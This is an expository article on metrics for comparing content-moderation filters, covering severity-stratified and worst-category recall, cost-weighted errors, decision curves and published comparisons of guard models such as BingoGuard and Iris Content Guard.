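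A disadvantage of partial ROC AUC is that it includes thresholds stricter than the one the operator will use. A platform that runs its filter at a false positive rate of 1% gets no benefit from good recall at 0.1%, but that recall still raises the score.

### How few items set the threshold

With 1,000 harmless test items, a threshold set at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) is based on the ten items the filter wrongly flags. Even if the items are a random sample of harmless traffic, the true FPR at that threshold could easily be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At a limit of 0.1%, the threshold is based on one flagged item. To base a 0.001% limit on ten flagged items, a developer would need a million harmless test items.

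Mislabeled threats can also distort the threshold. If the raters wrongly marked ten coded threats as harmless and the filter gave all ten high scores, those threats would use up the whole 1% allowance. The developer would then have to raise the threshold, and measured recall would fall.

### What a limit on false alarms leaves out

Filters A and B both have an FPR of 0.5%, so the two-filter example is already a comparison at a fixed FPR:

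| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Recall on all violations | 94% | 85% |
| Recall on mild violations | 95% | 85% |
| Recall on severe violations | 40% | 95% |

Recall on all violations is still higher for A, because 99% of the violations are mild. A stricter limit wouldn't solve this, since it changes which harmless messages set the threshold but not how much each threat counts. Partial ROC AUC has the same problem because it averages this same recall. Only the metric in the last row reverses the ranking.

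### Recall at each level of severity

The last two rows of the table are an example of severity-stratified recall, which is recall computed separately for each level of severity:

recall at a level = violations at that level that the filter flags / all violations at that level

Every level uses the same threshold. Overall recall is the average of the recall at each level, weighted by that level's share of the violations, so the most common level dominates it.

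To calculate severity-stratified recall, a test set needs graded labels. *BingoGuard* comes with 988 harmful chatbot responses that people have sorted into four levels. The researchers report the share of each level that seven filters caught, including these five:

| | Level 1 (mildest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (most severe) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard2 | 8.5% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 65.6% | 52.3% |
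| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% | 65.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 76.5% |
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 79.4% |

GPT-4o beats ShieldGemma overall only because it catches more of the mildest responses. ShieldGemma catches more at the other three severity levels, but its lead at level 4 is one percentage point, or a few responses, which is weak evidence that it is better on severe content. LlamaGuard2's drop from level 3 to level 4 is larger and more worrying.

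Unlike Filter A, all of these filters catch far more of the most severe responses than of the mildest. Kang and colleagues found something similar when they attacked filters with content altered to evade them. In tests based on the European Union's AI Act, the filters were harder to fool in the higher-risk categories, perhaps because the harm there is easier to recognize.

This is somewhat reassuring, but it may not hold for severe content that looks mild. *BingoGuard*'s levels depend largely on what is visible in the text, such as whether a response gives detailed instructions or endorses the harm. A coded threat can be severe without any of those signs. The test also contains no harmless responses, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100% at every level. Recall by level therefore needs to be read alongside a false positive rate, measured at the same threshold on another test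 set that includes harmless responses.

*BingoGuard*'s results suggest that raising an ordinary filter's threshold is an unreliable way to make it drop mild violations first and keep flagging severe ones. The test included 279 queries with several responses of different severity. LlamaGuard3's scores put the responses in the wrong order of severity for 56 of these queries, and BingoGuard's own scores did so for 80. Training a filter only to separate safe from unsafe content does little to make it score a severe violation above a mild one.

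Figures broken down by risk level can measure different things. *Case as Judge* uses 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform RedNote about antagonism between men and women, labeled safe, low-risk, mid-risk or high-risk. Its recall for each level is the share of that level's posts that a method labels correctly. A high-risk post labeled mid-risk counts as an error, even though a platform that flags both levels would still catch it. The paper's own method had a recall of 76.0% on low-risk posts and 90.1% on high-risk ones. When the researchers changed the policy, a fifth of the posts got new labels. Recall on high-risk posts then fell to 83.8%, while recall on mid-risk posts rose from 81.0% to 85.4%. These figures therefore depend on how the policy defines the levels as well as on the method.

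*ReasoningShield* (2025) presents a filter for the reasoning that language models write before they answer. It reports F1 separately for each of the filter's three levels: 93.0 for safe items, 82.4 for potentially harmful ones and 91.9 for harmful ones. The middle level is clearly the hardest, but F1 alone doesn't give the miss rate at any level.

Grading is also uncertain, and levels can be too coarse. When several people graded the same 200 *BingoGuard* samples, their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a multilingual filter, splits hate, sexual content, self-harm and misconduct into two levels each. When its developers matched OpenAI's categories to their own, they assigned sexual content meant to arouse and sexual content involving minors to the same level. Recall for that level could look good even if the filter missed most of the content involving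 minors.

### Worst-category recall

Many test sets have labels for the type of harm but not for its severity. Those labels are enough to compute worst-category recall, the lowest recall in any category, so high recall in one category can't offset low recall in another. If insults and threats are separate categories in the two-filter example, worst-category recall is 40% for A and 85% for B, which ranks B higher.

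A filter's detection rate can be much lower in its worst category than on average. *HazardAuditor* (2026), a filter for AI agents that operate computers, caught 81.3% of the unsafe queries in one test, including 96.5% of those about malicious code but 43.0% of those about resource abuse. Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests at the 5% limit but 61.1% of those about chemical weapons.

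The lowest recall in any category may partly reflect bad luck. Suppose a filter's true recall is 90% in each of ten categories, and the test has 20 violations per category. There is about a three-in-four chance that at least one category will have a measured recall of 80% or less.

A low FPR limit makes the results more uncertain. At a 1% limit, *ExpGuard* and WildGuard both caught an average of 64.2% of harmful responses across finance, medicine and law. Both did worst in medicine, where ExpGuard caught 42.7% and WildGuard 47.7%. But the published rates imply that the medical part had only about 187 harmless responses, so the 1% threshold depended on one or two of them. At a 5% limit, which allows about nine false alarms, ExpGuard led in medicine by 74.9% to 66.3%.

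Worst-category recall, like macro F1, gives every category equal weight, so weakness on spam counts as much as weakness on death threats. It also doesn't distinguish severe from mild violations within a category. When the labels record severity, recall on the severe items in each category is more useful, although some of those groups will be very small.

### A limit on false alarms is an average too

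A limit on the false positive rate (FPR) applies to harmless content as a whole, so a filter can meet it while flagging a much larger share of some people's messages. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested filters that Anthropic had trained to block information about chemical weapons. The filters flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a harder, graduate-level one.

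Suppose hard chemistry questions are 1% of a service's harmless traffic and the filter flags 26% of them. These flags add only 0.26 percentage points to the overall false positive rate (FPR). If the filter flags 0.24% of the other harmless traffic, it meets an overall FPR limit of 0.5%, even though it flags about one in four hard chemistry questions.

The choice of test set can have an equally large effect. In *ExpGuard*'s comparison, WildGuard flagged 1.2% of the safe prompts in one public set and 41.2% in another. Some of that gap probably comes from different standards for what is safe, but a single false positive rate for WildGuard would still mean little.

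Setting a separate threshold for each type of harm is one way to deal with uneven error rates. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that teams can do this with Iris Content Guard's 14 scores. A platform could then accept more false alarms about chemical weapons than about insults. How many more depends on how much worse it is to miss instructions for a weapon than to miss an insult.

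## How can errors be weighted by cost and severity?

A platform can put a number on how much worse one error is than another and then add up the cost of all the errors a filter makes. Statisticians call the total, or its average per item, the expected cost:

cost = (weight of a mild miss × mild misses) + (weight of a severe miss × severe misses) + (cost of a false alarm × false alarms)

Each additional severity level adds a term to the weighted sum. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so a mild miss can have a weight of 1.

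### The break-even weight

Suppose that in the two-filter example a missed threat is as bad as 100 missed insults. Filter A misses 500 insults and 60 threats, so its missed harm is 500 + 60 × 100 = 6,500. Filter B misses 1,500 insults and 5 threats, so its missed harm is 1,500 + 5 × 100 = 2,000. Each filter also flags 5,000 harmless messages, which adds the same amount to both totals, so B is better.

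The weight of 100 is only an assumption, but a buyer can also work out the weight *w* at which the two filters do equal harm:

500 + 60*w* = 1,500 + 5*w*, so *w* = 1,000 / 55, or about 18

B is better if a missed threat is more than about 18 times as bad as a missed insult. A buyer who can't decide whether it is 50 or 500 times as bad can still choose B with confidence.

The break-even weight would change if the filters raised different numbers of false alarms. Suppose B flagged 10,000 harmless messages instead of 5,000, and five false alarms were as bad as one missed insult. The extra false alarms would be as bad as 1,000 missed insults, and the break-even weight would then be about 36.

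Weights also affect which messages a filter should flag. Suppose a false alarm and a missed insult each carry a penalty of 1, and a missed threat carries a penalty of 100. One message has a 2% chance of being a threat and is otherwise harmless. The expected penalty is 0.02 × 100 = 2 for passing it and 0.98 for flagging it, so the filter should flag it. Another message has a 40% chance of being an insult and is otherwise harmless. The expected penalty is 0.4 for passing it and 0.6 for flagging it, so the filter should let it through. A filter that scores only the chance of a violation would rank these messages in the wrong order, because it would score the second 20 times higher. To act on severity weights, a platform needs a model that scores severe violations separately.

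### The cost function in speaker recognition

Researchers in speaker recognition have long compared systems by cost. NIST, the US standards agency, has run evaluations since 1996 in which systems decide whether a particular person is speaking in a recording. Eleven teams took part in the 2024 round, according to Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*. The evaluation plan, NIST (2024), scores them with a detection cost function:

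detection cost = (cost of a miss × base rate × miss rate) + (cost of a false alarm × (1 − base rate) × FPR)

The error rates come from the test, but NIST chooses the base rate. This separation would be useful for content filters because a developer could measure the miss rate on a test set with a thousand threats, then use the much lower base rate of real traffic in the formula.

In 2024 NIST set the costs of a miss and a false positive to 1 and calculated a system's expected cost at base rates of 1% and 0.5%. It divided each result by the expected cost of the better of two trivial systems, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no, and then averaged the two ratios. At a base rate of 1%, the ratio equals the miss rate plus 99 times the FPR, and a score of 1 is no better than always answering no. Filter A would score 0.56 and Filter B 0.65, so A again does better.

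NIST calculates the cost twice, first with a threshold set in advance from the stated costs and then with the best threshold found afterwards. The difference is the cost due to a badly set threshold rather than a weak model. NIST also splits the audio test into eight groups, by the speaker's gender and by whether the recordings match in language and source type, and weights each group equally. A filter developer could do the same with languages or kinds of user.

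The basic function has one kind of miss and one kind of false alarm. Speaker recognition systems must also reject spoofing attacks, in which someone imitates the target's voice. *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) uses an extended function that gives these attacks their own cost, base rate and error rate. Content filters need the same extension for misses, with one term for each level of severity. With a weight of 1 for insults and 100 for threats, the total cost of Filter A's misses is (1 × 0.0099 × 0.0505) + (100 × 0.0001 × 0.60) = 0.0065 per message, or 6,500 per million, as before.

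### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers usually express the same trade-off as a benefit. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 because, as *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains, ordinary accuracy statistics didn't show whether a model was worth using, and full decision analyses were too unwieldy for routine work. Their method starts with the lowest probability of disease, *t*, at which a doctor or patient would want treatment. Net benefit is then:

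net benefit = (correct catches − false alarms × *t* / (1 − *t*)) / all cases

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates error weighting with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Doctors often choose advanced over conservative surgery when that risk is at least 10%. This threshold implies accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, so a false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a correct catch. Among 894 women, the model correctly flagged 414 malignant tumors and wrongly flagged 164 benign ones. Its net benefit was (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.44. Giving everyone advanced surgery would have scored 0.43, and giving it to no one would have scored 0.

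Clinicians in different countries preferred thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. A decision curve handles this by plotting net benefit at every threshold in the range. The model beat both default policies across that range, so the clinicians could agree that it was useful without agreeing on a threshold. Decision curves can also show which model is better when other metrics can't. *Decision curve analysis* cites two models of prostate cancer risk, one of which had the higher ROC AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but less accurate probabilities.

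Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and warn most strongly against F1, the only one that failed both their criteria. One criterion is that a measure's expected score should be best when the probabilities are correct. When they adjusted a tumor model's probabilities to fit the data better, its accuracy and F1 got clearly worse.

Filter A still has the higher net benefit. At their current thresholds, A catches 945 more violations per million messages than B, with the same number of false alarms, so A leads by that amount for any value of *t*. The formula weights misses relative to false alarms, but it counts a missed threat the same as a missed insult.

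Weighting each catch by severity fixes this. If a threat counts as much as 100 insults, A's catches are worth 9,400 + 4,000 = 13,400 and B's are worth 8,400 + 9,500 = 17,900. B's total is 4,500 higher, so it misses that much less harm than A.

### When the costs are uncertain

A cost curve shows the expected cost of each model over a range of cost ratios, and some versions also vary the base rate. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared language models as moderators in this way, using about 1,400 items from seven public test sets. With λ for the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, the cost per item is:

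cost = (1 − base rate) × FPR + base rate × λ × miss rate

Hu reports that when at most 5% of content is harmful, the preferred model is OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful items but flagged only 9.8% of harmless ones. Qwen2.5-32B missed 8.7% and flagged 18.6%. When violations are rare, false alarms can make up most of the total cost, so a model that misses more than half of the harmful content can look like the best choice.

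The comparison leaves out the option of using no filter. At a base rate of 5%, with both errors weighted equally, the cost per item is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen, but only 0.05 for flagging nothing. Any cost of a miss high enough to make OLMo better than no filter also makes Qwen better than OLMo, so at these error rates OLMo never has the lowest cost of the three options. Decision curves avoid this mistake because they always include the default policies.

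Hand's H-measure turns a cost curve into a single number by averaging the filter's lowest possible cost at each cost ratio, using the same weights for every filter. Someone has to choose those weights, and Hand first proposed a standard set that treated the two kinds of error symmetrically. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, changed it after hearing from researchers with very unbalanced data, including one whose rarer class made up 0.032% of cases. The new default gives the most weight to the cost ratio that equals the ratio of class sizes. If 1% of messages are violations, the most heavily weighted ratio counts one miss as 99 false alarms.

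This default is much less strict than its peak suggests, because the weights are spread widely around that peak. At a base rate of 1%, about a quarter of the total weight falls on settings where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only about 2% falls on settings where a miss is worse than 99 false alarms. A platform that cares about threats should therefore choose its own weights. Hand and Anagnostopoulos also recommend this, and suggest reporting the result alongside the standard one.

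*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging only over plausible cost ratios. The method starts from the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. This score equals the average cost of a model's decisions when every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the operator always uses the threshold that fits the costs. The paper's version limits the range of thresholds, so a platform that thinks a miss is as bad as 20 to 1,000 false alarms would average over thresholds from about 0.1% to 5%. As with net benefit and the H-measure, all violations still count the same unless the platform applies the method to severe content separately.

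### A limit on false alarms instead of a price

A platform can avoid naming a cost ratio between misses and false alarms by limiting the false positive rate and picking the filter with the highest recall within that limit. The choice still implies a ratio, which varies with the filter. Suppose that 100 more false alarms would let one filter catch ten more violations and another filter only one more. By stopping at the limit, the platform treats a miss as no worse than 10 false alarms with the first filter but possibly as bad as 100 with the second.

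Van Calster and colleagues see no basis in decision theory for fixed minimums such as "find at least 90% of the cancers." Such a rule can require very different thresholds depending on the model and on how common the disease is.

The objection is weaker when the limit reflects a real constraint. Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions that an operator can make one at a time from decisions that share a fixed budget, such as the number of intensive care beds. Automatic warning labels can be decided one post at a time, so a cost per error suits them. A review team that can read 14,000 posts a day has a fixed budget, so recall within that budget is a natural measure.

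However, reviewers read every flagged item, so their budget limits the total number of flags rather than the FPR. Filters A and B have the same FPR, but A flags 14,440 messages and B flags 13,495. A team that can review 14,000 messages could read all of B's flags and have room to lower B's threshold, but it would leave 440 of A's flags unread.

### Exposure

A missed post that a million people see usually does more harm than one that nobody opens. To include this, a platform can multiply the weight of each missed item by its number of views:

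exposure-weighted harm = sum over missed items of (severity weight × views)

Weighting errors by views as well as severity can reverse the ranking of the filters again. Suppose that each missed insult in the two-filter example gets 1,000 views, because insults appear in popular threads, and each missed threat gets 10. With a weight of 100 for threats, A's total is 500 × 1,000 + 60 × 10 × 100 = 560,000, and B's is 1,500 × 1,000 + 5 × 10 × 100 = 1,505,000. A now has the lower total, so it is better, and it stays better unless one view of a threat is worse than about 1,800 views of an insult.

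Weighting errors by views is reasonable for gore or slurs, which harm the people who see them. It makes much less sense for a threat, whose target may be its only reader, or for grooming. A single capable reader could do great harm with instructions for a weapon. A platform should therefore multiply by views only for kinds of content whose harm grows with the audience.

Researchers have suggested a related correction for tests of chatbots. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how common such requests are in real use. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from one benchmark and request frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations:

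| Category | Failure rate | Share of real requests | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The last column applies the formula to the paper's inputs. The paper reports about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but the formula doesn't give those values.

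The correction improves on a plain failure rate, which treats every category as equally common. But it amounts to the expected-cost formula with every weight set to 1, so rare harms rank last however bad they are. A failure on self-harm would have to be about 800 times as bad as one on sexual content for the two categories to rank equally. A team that worked down this list would spend its time on sexual content, some of which may be harmless between adults.

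Yu and colleagues recommend grading severity as a separate step, and they combine the two steps in a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health. For conversations about suicide attempts that led to injury, they estimate that the potential harm from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol is about 14 times that from Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5, although both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The difference in estimated harm comes mostly from usage, since the estimate assumes platform shares of 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. The harm estimate could help a health agency decide which company to approach first, but the rate of inadequate responses is more relevant to a parent choosing a chatbot.

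### Where severity weights come from

Few benchmarks provide weights that a filter developer could use. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with prior research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on their developers' judgment or a language model's ratings, or give no reason.

*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, takes the second approach. GPT-4o scored the severity of each item from 0 to 10, with 1 to 3 for minor, reversible harm and 7 to 10 for lethal or catastrophic harm. These scores are useful for sorting items into groups, but they would make poor cost weights. A catastrophe could count for at most ten times as much as the mildest harm, so filter A would rank higher with any weights from this scale, because B needs a ratio above 18.

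Ratios are larger when the public can answer without an upper limit. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, the American ratio between the worst and the mildest content was almost 15, which still slightly favors A. But this figure is an imperfect cost ratio. One respondent proposed a fine of 10 to the power of 17, so the researchers capped the top 5% of answers. They then rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 to 550,000, which preserves the order and relative spacing of the fines but not the ratios between them. The survey also compared child exploitation imagery with clickbait, rather than threats with insults.

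Countries disagreed about some content that many people would consider severe. Their rankings of sexualized content about minors differed by up to 45 places out of 66. A global platform that took its weights from one country would therefore impose that country's priorities on everyone else.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of AI advice on real medical consultations, provides a more careful model. In it, 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions using the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity. Omitting a needed action also counts as an error, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24 in the overall score. The researchers chose these weights by searching for values that kept the ranking of models stable. That stability is useful, but it doesn't show that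 a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one.

In the two-filter example, the better filter depends on which weights the buyer uses:

| Source of the weights | Severe miss, if a mild miss is 1 | Missed harm, Filter A | Missed harm, Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recall, which counts all misses equally | 1 | 560 | 1,505 |
| Largest ratio on a scale from 1 to 10 | 10 | 1,100 | 1,550 |
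| American answers in the survey by Jiang and colleagues | 15 | 1,400 | 1,575 |
| Medical weights of Wu and colleagues | 24 | 1,940 | 1,620 |
| The weight assumed at the start | 100 | 6,500 | 2,000 |

None of these sources measured how much worse a missed threat is than a missed insult. A survey could estimate this better by asking people to make choices instead of naming amounts. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, 2,564 respondents decided whether to remove particular posts containing false claims about subjects such as vaccines and the Holocaust, and whether to penalize the accounts. A similar survey could ask which of two sets of missed messages is worse.

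Court-awarded damages are another source of cost weights. Yu and colleagues use average damages of about $31,600 to estimate that a chatbot's copyright failures would create roughly $10,000 a year in liability for a medium-sized platform. Damages are at least public and independent of the developer, but this calculation counts only what the company would pay. It assumes that 0.2% of infringements lead to litigation, so the other 99.8% add nothing to the estimate.

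*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) weights each item by how strongly raters agree on it, without asking about harm. The weight is the absolute value of log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)). An error on a comment that raters call toxic by ten votes to none counts about seven times as much as an error on one that splits them six to four. On Jigsaw's comments, one simple model had an error rate of 5.3% but a weighted error of 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on comments that raters also found difficult.

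That is reassuring about clear cases, but a clear case isn't necessarily a severe one. All ten raters might flag an obvious insult but split over a coded threat, and the method would then count missing the threat as the smaller error.

### The dispute over weights

The main objection to weighting errors is that the weights are arbitrary. Even supporters of cost-based metrics partly agree. Hand and Anagnostopoulos describe an "intrinsic and fundamental arbitrariness" in choosing a distribution of costs, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* calls the ratio of harms "typically subjective". *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) notes that defenders of ROC AUC reject the H-measure for imposing a guessed distribution. Arbitrary weights are also easy to abuse, because a company that chooses them after seeing the results can make almost any filter look best.

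The usual reply is that every metric weights errors, even if nobody states the weights. Flores and colleagues point out that accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which in criminal sentencing would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They used a language model to examine 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common metric at two of them. F1 also has implied costs. Refusing to choose weights therefore doesn't make a comparison neutral, but this argument doesn't help anyone choose the right ones.

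Kang and Mussmann argue that even approximate costs are more informative than equal ones. This is true only if the approximate costs are closer to the true costs than equal costs are. For someone who thinks a threat is 100 times as bad as an insult, weighting threats 30 times as heavily is more accurate than weighting the two equally. But if raters often disagree about threats, weights based on their agreement could be worse than equal weights.

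A developer can avoid much of the dispute over weights by publishing the misses at each level of severity and the break-even point, which is the weight at which the preferred filter changes. Readers can then apply their own values. If the whole range of weights that people defend is on one side of the break-even point, the exact weight doesn't affect the choice. In the two-filter example, the survey's weight of 15 and the medical benchmark's 24 are on opposite sides of the break-even point of 18, so people who accept different weights would disagree about which filter to buy. A company that needs a single score can publish its weights before the test so that it can't choose them to suit the result.

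A deeper objection to weighting is that no number of lesser harms can offset some serious ones. If missing a credible threat counts 100 times as much as missing an insult, a filter can miss one more threat and still score better by stopping 101 more insults. Many people would reject that trade for any number of insults, and even more firmly if the filter missed child abuse material instead of a threat. Raising the weight doesn't answer their objection, because they object to adding the two kinds of harm together.

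A platform can respect this view by setting a limit on severe misses and comparing error costs only among the filters that meet it. If it requires at least 90% recall on threats, Filter B passes with 95% and Filter A fails with 40%, regardless of how many insults A catches. This seems best for the worst categories, since people can often agree that a miss rate is unacceptable without agreeing on the cost of each miss.

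Hard limits don't remove trade-offs. Only a filter that flags everything is sure to miss nothing, so any limit below 100% allows some severe misses to spare harmless messages. A filter also gets no credit for exceeding the limit, and a small difference in test results can determine whether it passes. With 100 threats in the test, a filter whose true recall is 88% would meet a 90% limit about one time in three.

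## Does the choice of metric change which filter is chosen?

In the invented two-filter example, a buyer who goes by F1 picks Filter A, and one who goes by recall on threats picks Filter B. Several recent studies tested real filters and published more than one metric for each, and changing the metric often changes which filter is chosen, sometimes by a wide margin. Nearly all of these reversals come from limiting false alarms, and very few from separating severe violations from mild ones.

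### Reasoning before the verdict

Some filters are language models that write out their reasoning before they decide. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested whether this helps. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 128,000 examples that included written reasoning, then ran it both with reasoning before the verdict and with an immediate verdict. The nine test sets covered user prompts and chatbot responses, and included real chatbot messages from ToxicChat and OpenAI's public moderation dataset.

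| Average over the test sets | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| ROC AUC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at 3% FPR | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 3.7% | 19.8% |

The accuracy figures use a threshold of 0.5, at which the reasoning mode flagged 15.3% of safe items. On the platform in the two-filter example, that rate would produce about 151,000 false alarms. An operator who can tolerate that many gets a more accurate filter with reasoning on, but one who can tolerate flagging only 1% of safe items catches almost three times as many violations with reasoning off.

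Chegini and colleagues also ran eight general-purpose models with reasoning on and off, bringing the number of safety comparisons to nine. Reasoning gave higher accuracy in seven of them, but turning it off gave higher recall at 1% FPR in all nine. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore have picked the worse mode for a strict false-positive limit in seven of the nine comparisons.

ROC AUC would have been a better guide here, since it was higher without reasoning in seven of the nine comparisons. But it was a much worse guide on a second task, in which models checked whether a set of documents supported an answer. Across ten comparisons, recall at 1% FPR was always higher without reasoning, while ROC AUC was higher with reasoning in seven.

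Some of the results for single test sets are based on very little data. On the XSTest set, the trained filter caught none of the violations at 1% FPR when it used reasoning and 78.2% when it didn't. Ovalle and colleagues count 368 harmless responses in that set, so three of them determine the threshold. But the larger sets show the same pattern. On ToxicChat, recall at 1% FPR was 27.3% with reasoning and 63.0% without.

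### How reasoning pushes harmless items to the top

When the filter used reasoning, most of its scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including scores for items it got wrong. Without reasoning, more of its scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes tended to be less confident.

To see how this happened, Chegini and colleagues cut off the reasoning after each word or word fragment and recorded the score. One harmless message started with a 9% probability of being unsafe and reached 99% as the model reasoned its way to the wrong answer. On average, the scores of wrongly flagged items rose steadily during the reasoning. Some of that rise is expected from the method, because an item counts as wrongly flagged only if its final score is high. But a final score just above 50% would have been enough, and the scores ended close to 100%.

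Recall at a fixed FPR depends only on the order of the items, so pushing every score toward 0 or 1 wouldn't change it if the order stayed the same. Harmless items lower recall when they score as high as the clearest violations or higher. An operator can remove those false alarms only by raising the threshold above their scores, which makes the filter miss every violation that scored the same or lower.

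For the same reason, a developer can't fix the problem by making the scores less confident. Hu tried temperature scaling, a standard way to do this, on six general-purpose models. It reduced the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it didn't change the order of the items, so it wouldn't change recall at 1% FPR either.

Averaging the scores from the two modes does change the order, and it worked fairly well. For the five general-purpose models whose averaged scores Chegini and colleagues report on the safety test sets, accuracy was at most one percentage point below that of the better mode, and recall at 1% FPR was at most about three points below. But the operator has to run the model twice on every item.

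In another test, models were told to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised one reasoning model's recall at a 1% false positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1%, but turning reasoning off still worked better overall.

Reasoning can also help at a strict limit on false positives. On questions about COVID-19 research in the document-checking task, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers at a 1% false positive rate with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, its false positive rate on that set was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so there were few confident mistakes to exclude.

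### Two ways to read one model's confidence

A developer can get a score from a language model by reading the probabilities it assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe", or by asking it to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues compared the two methods on QwQ-32B, using the same prompts for both:

| Average over the safety test sets | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
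|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the two scores | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Recall at 1% FPR, word probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Recall at 1% FPR, stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, the word probabilities caught three times as many violations as stated confidence did. But someone who saw only the correlations would probably treat the two scores as interchangeable. On one test set, BeaverTails, the correlation was 0.90, yet recall was 20.0% with word probabilities and zero with stated confidence.

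The likely reason is that models output only a few different scores. Suppose a model outputs "unsafe, 95" for 60% of violations and 2% of harmless items, and never gives a higher score. No threshold can separate these items, so the operator must flag all of them, which breaks the 1% limit, or none of them, which makes recall zero. These ties barely affect a correlation over all the items.

The reading method also affects whether reasoning looks helpful. Reasoning lowered recall when the researchers used word probabilities and raised it when they used stated confidence. With reasoning, the two methods had similar average recall but differed a lot on individual test sets. Stated confidence caught 29.0% of violations in OpenAI's moderation dataset, compared with 6.7% for word probabilities. On XSTest, word probabilities caught 73.1%, compared with 42.3% for stated confidence.

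### Iris Content Guard and its rivals

The best evidence on current models comes from Ovalle and colleagues, who compared Iris Content Guard with seven other models on 3,195 user requests and 4,338 chatbot responses. These are the results on requests for Iris and four of the others:

| | F1 | Safe requests flagged by default | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
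| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 11.1% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% |

DeepSeek almost ties with Iris on F1 but is 32 points behind at a 5% FPR. By default, DeepSeek flagged 148 safe requests, and its F1 implies that it caught about 1,291 of the 1,479 harmful ones. To meet the 5% limit, it could flag at most 85 safe requests, and it then caught only 689 harmful ones. Avoiding roughly 60 false alarms therefore made it miss about 600 more harmful requests. Iris had to avoid at least 114 false alarms to meet the limit, but missed only about 180 more harmful requests.

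DeepSeek reasons before it answers, and its scores cluster near 0 and 1, as in the Apple study. When Ovalle and colleagues lowered the models' reasoning effort, DeepSeek and Qwen3.8 caught more at the 5% limit, but GLM and both sizes of GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught less. It's therefore hard to predict whether a given model will do better with less reasoning, so a developer has to test both settings at the intended limit.

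Iris ranks first on F1 and at both limits, so a buyer who can use it would choose it by either metric. The metric matters more to a buyer who can't use Iris, perhaps because it is intended only for English. Going by F1, that buyer would choose DeepSeek to screen requests. But at a 5% limit, Qwen3.8 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B both catch many more violations than DeepSeek, even though GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B's F1 is 12 points lower.

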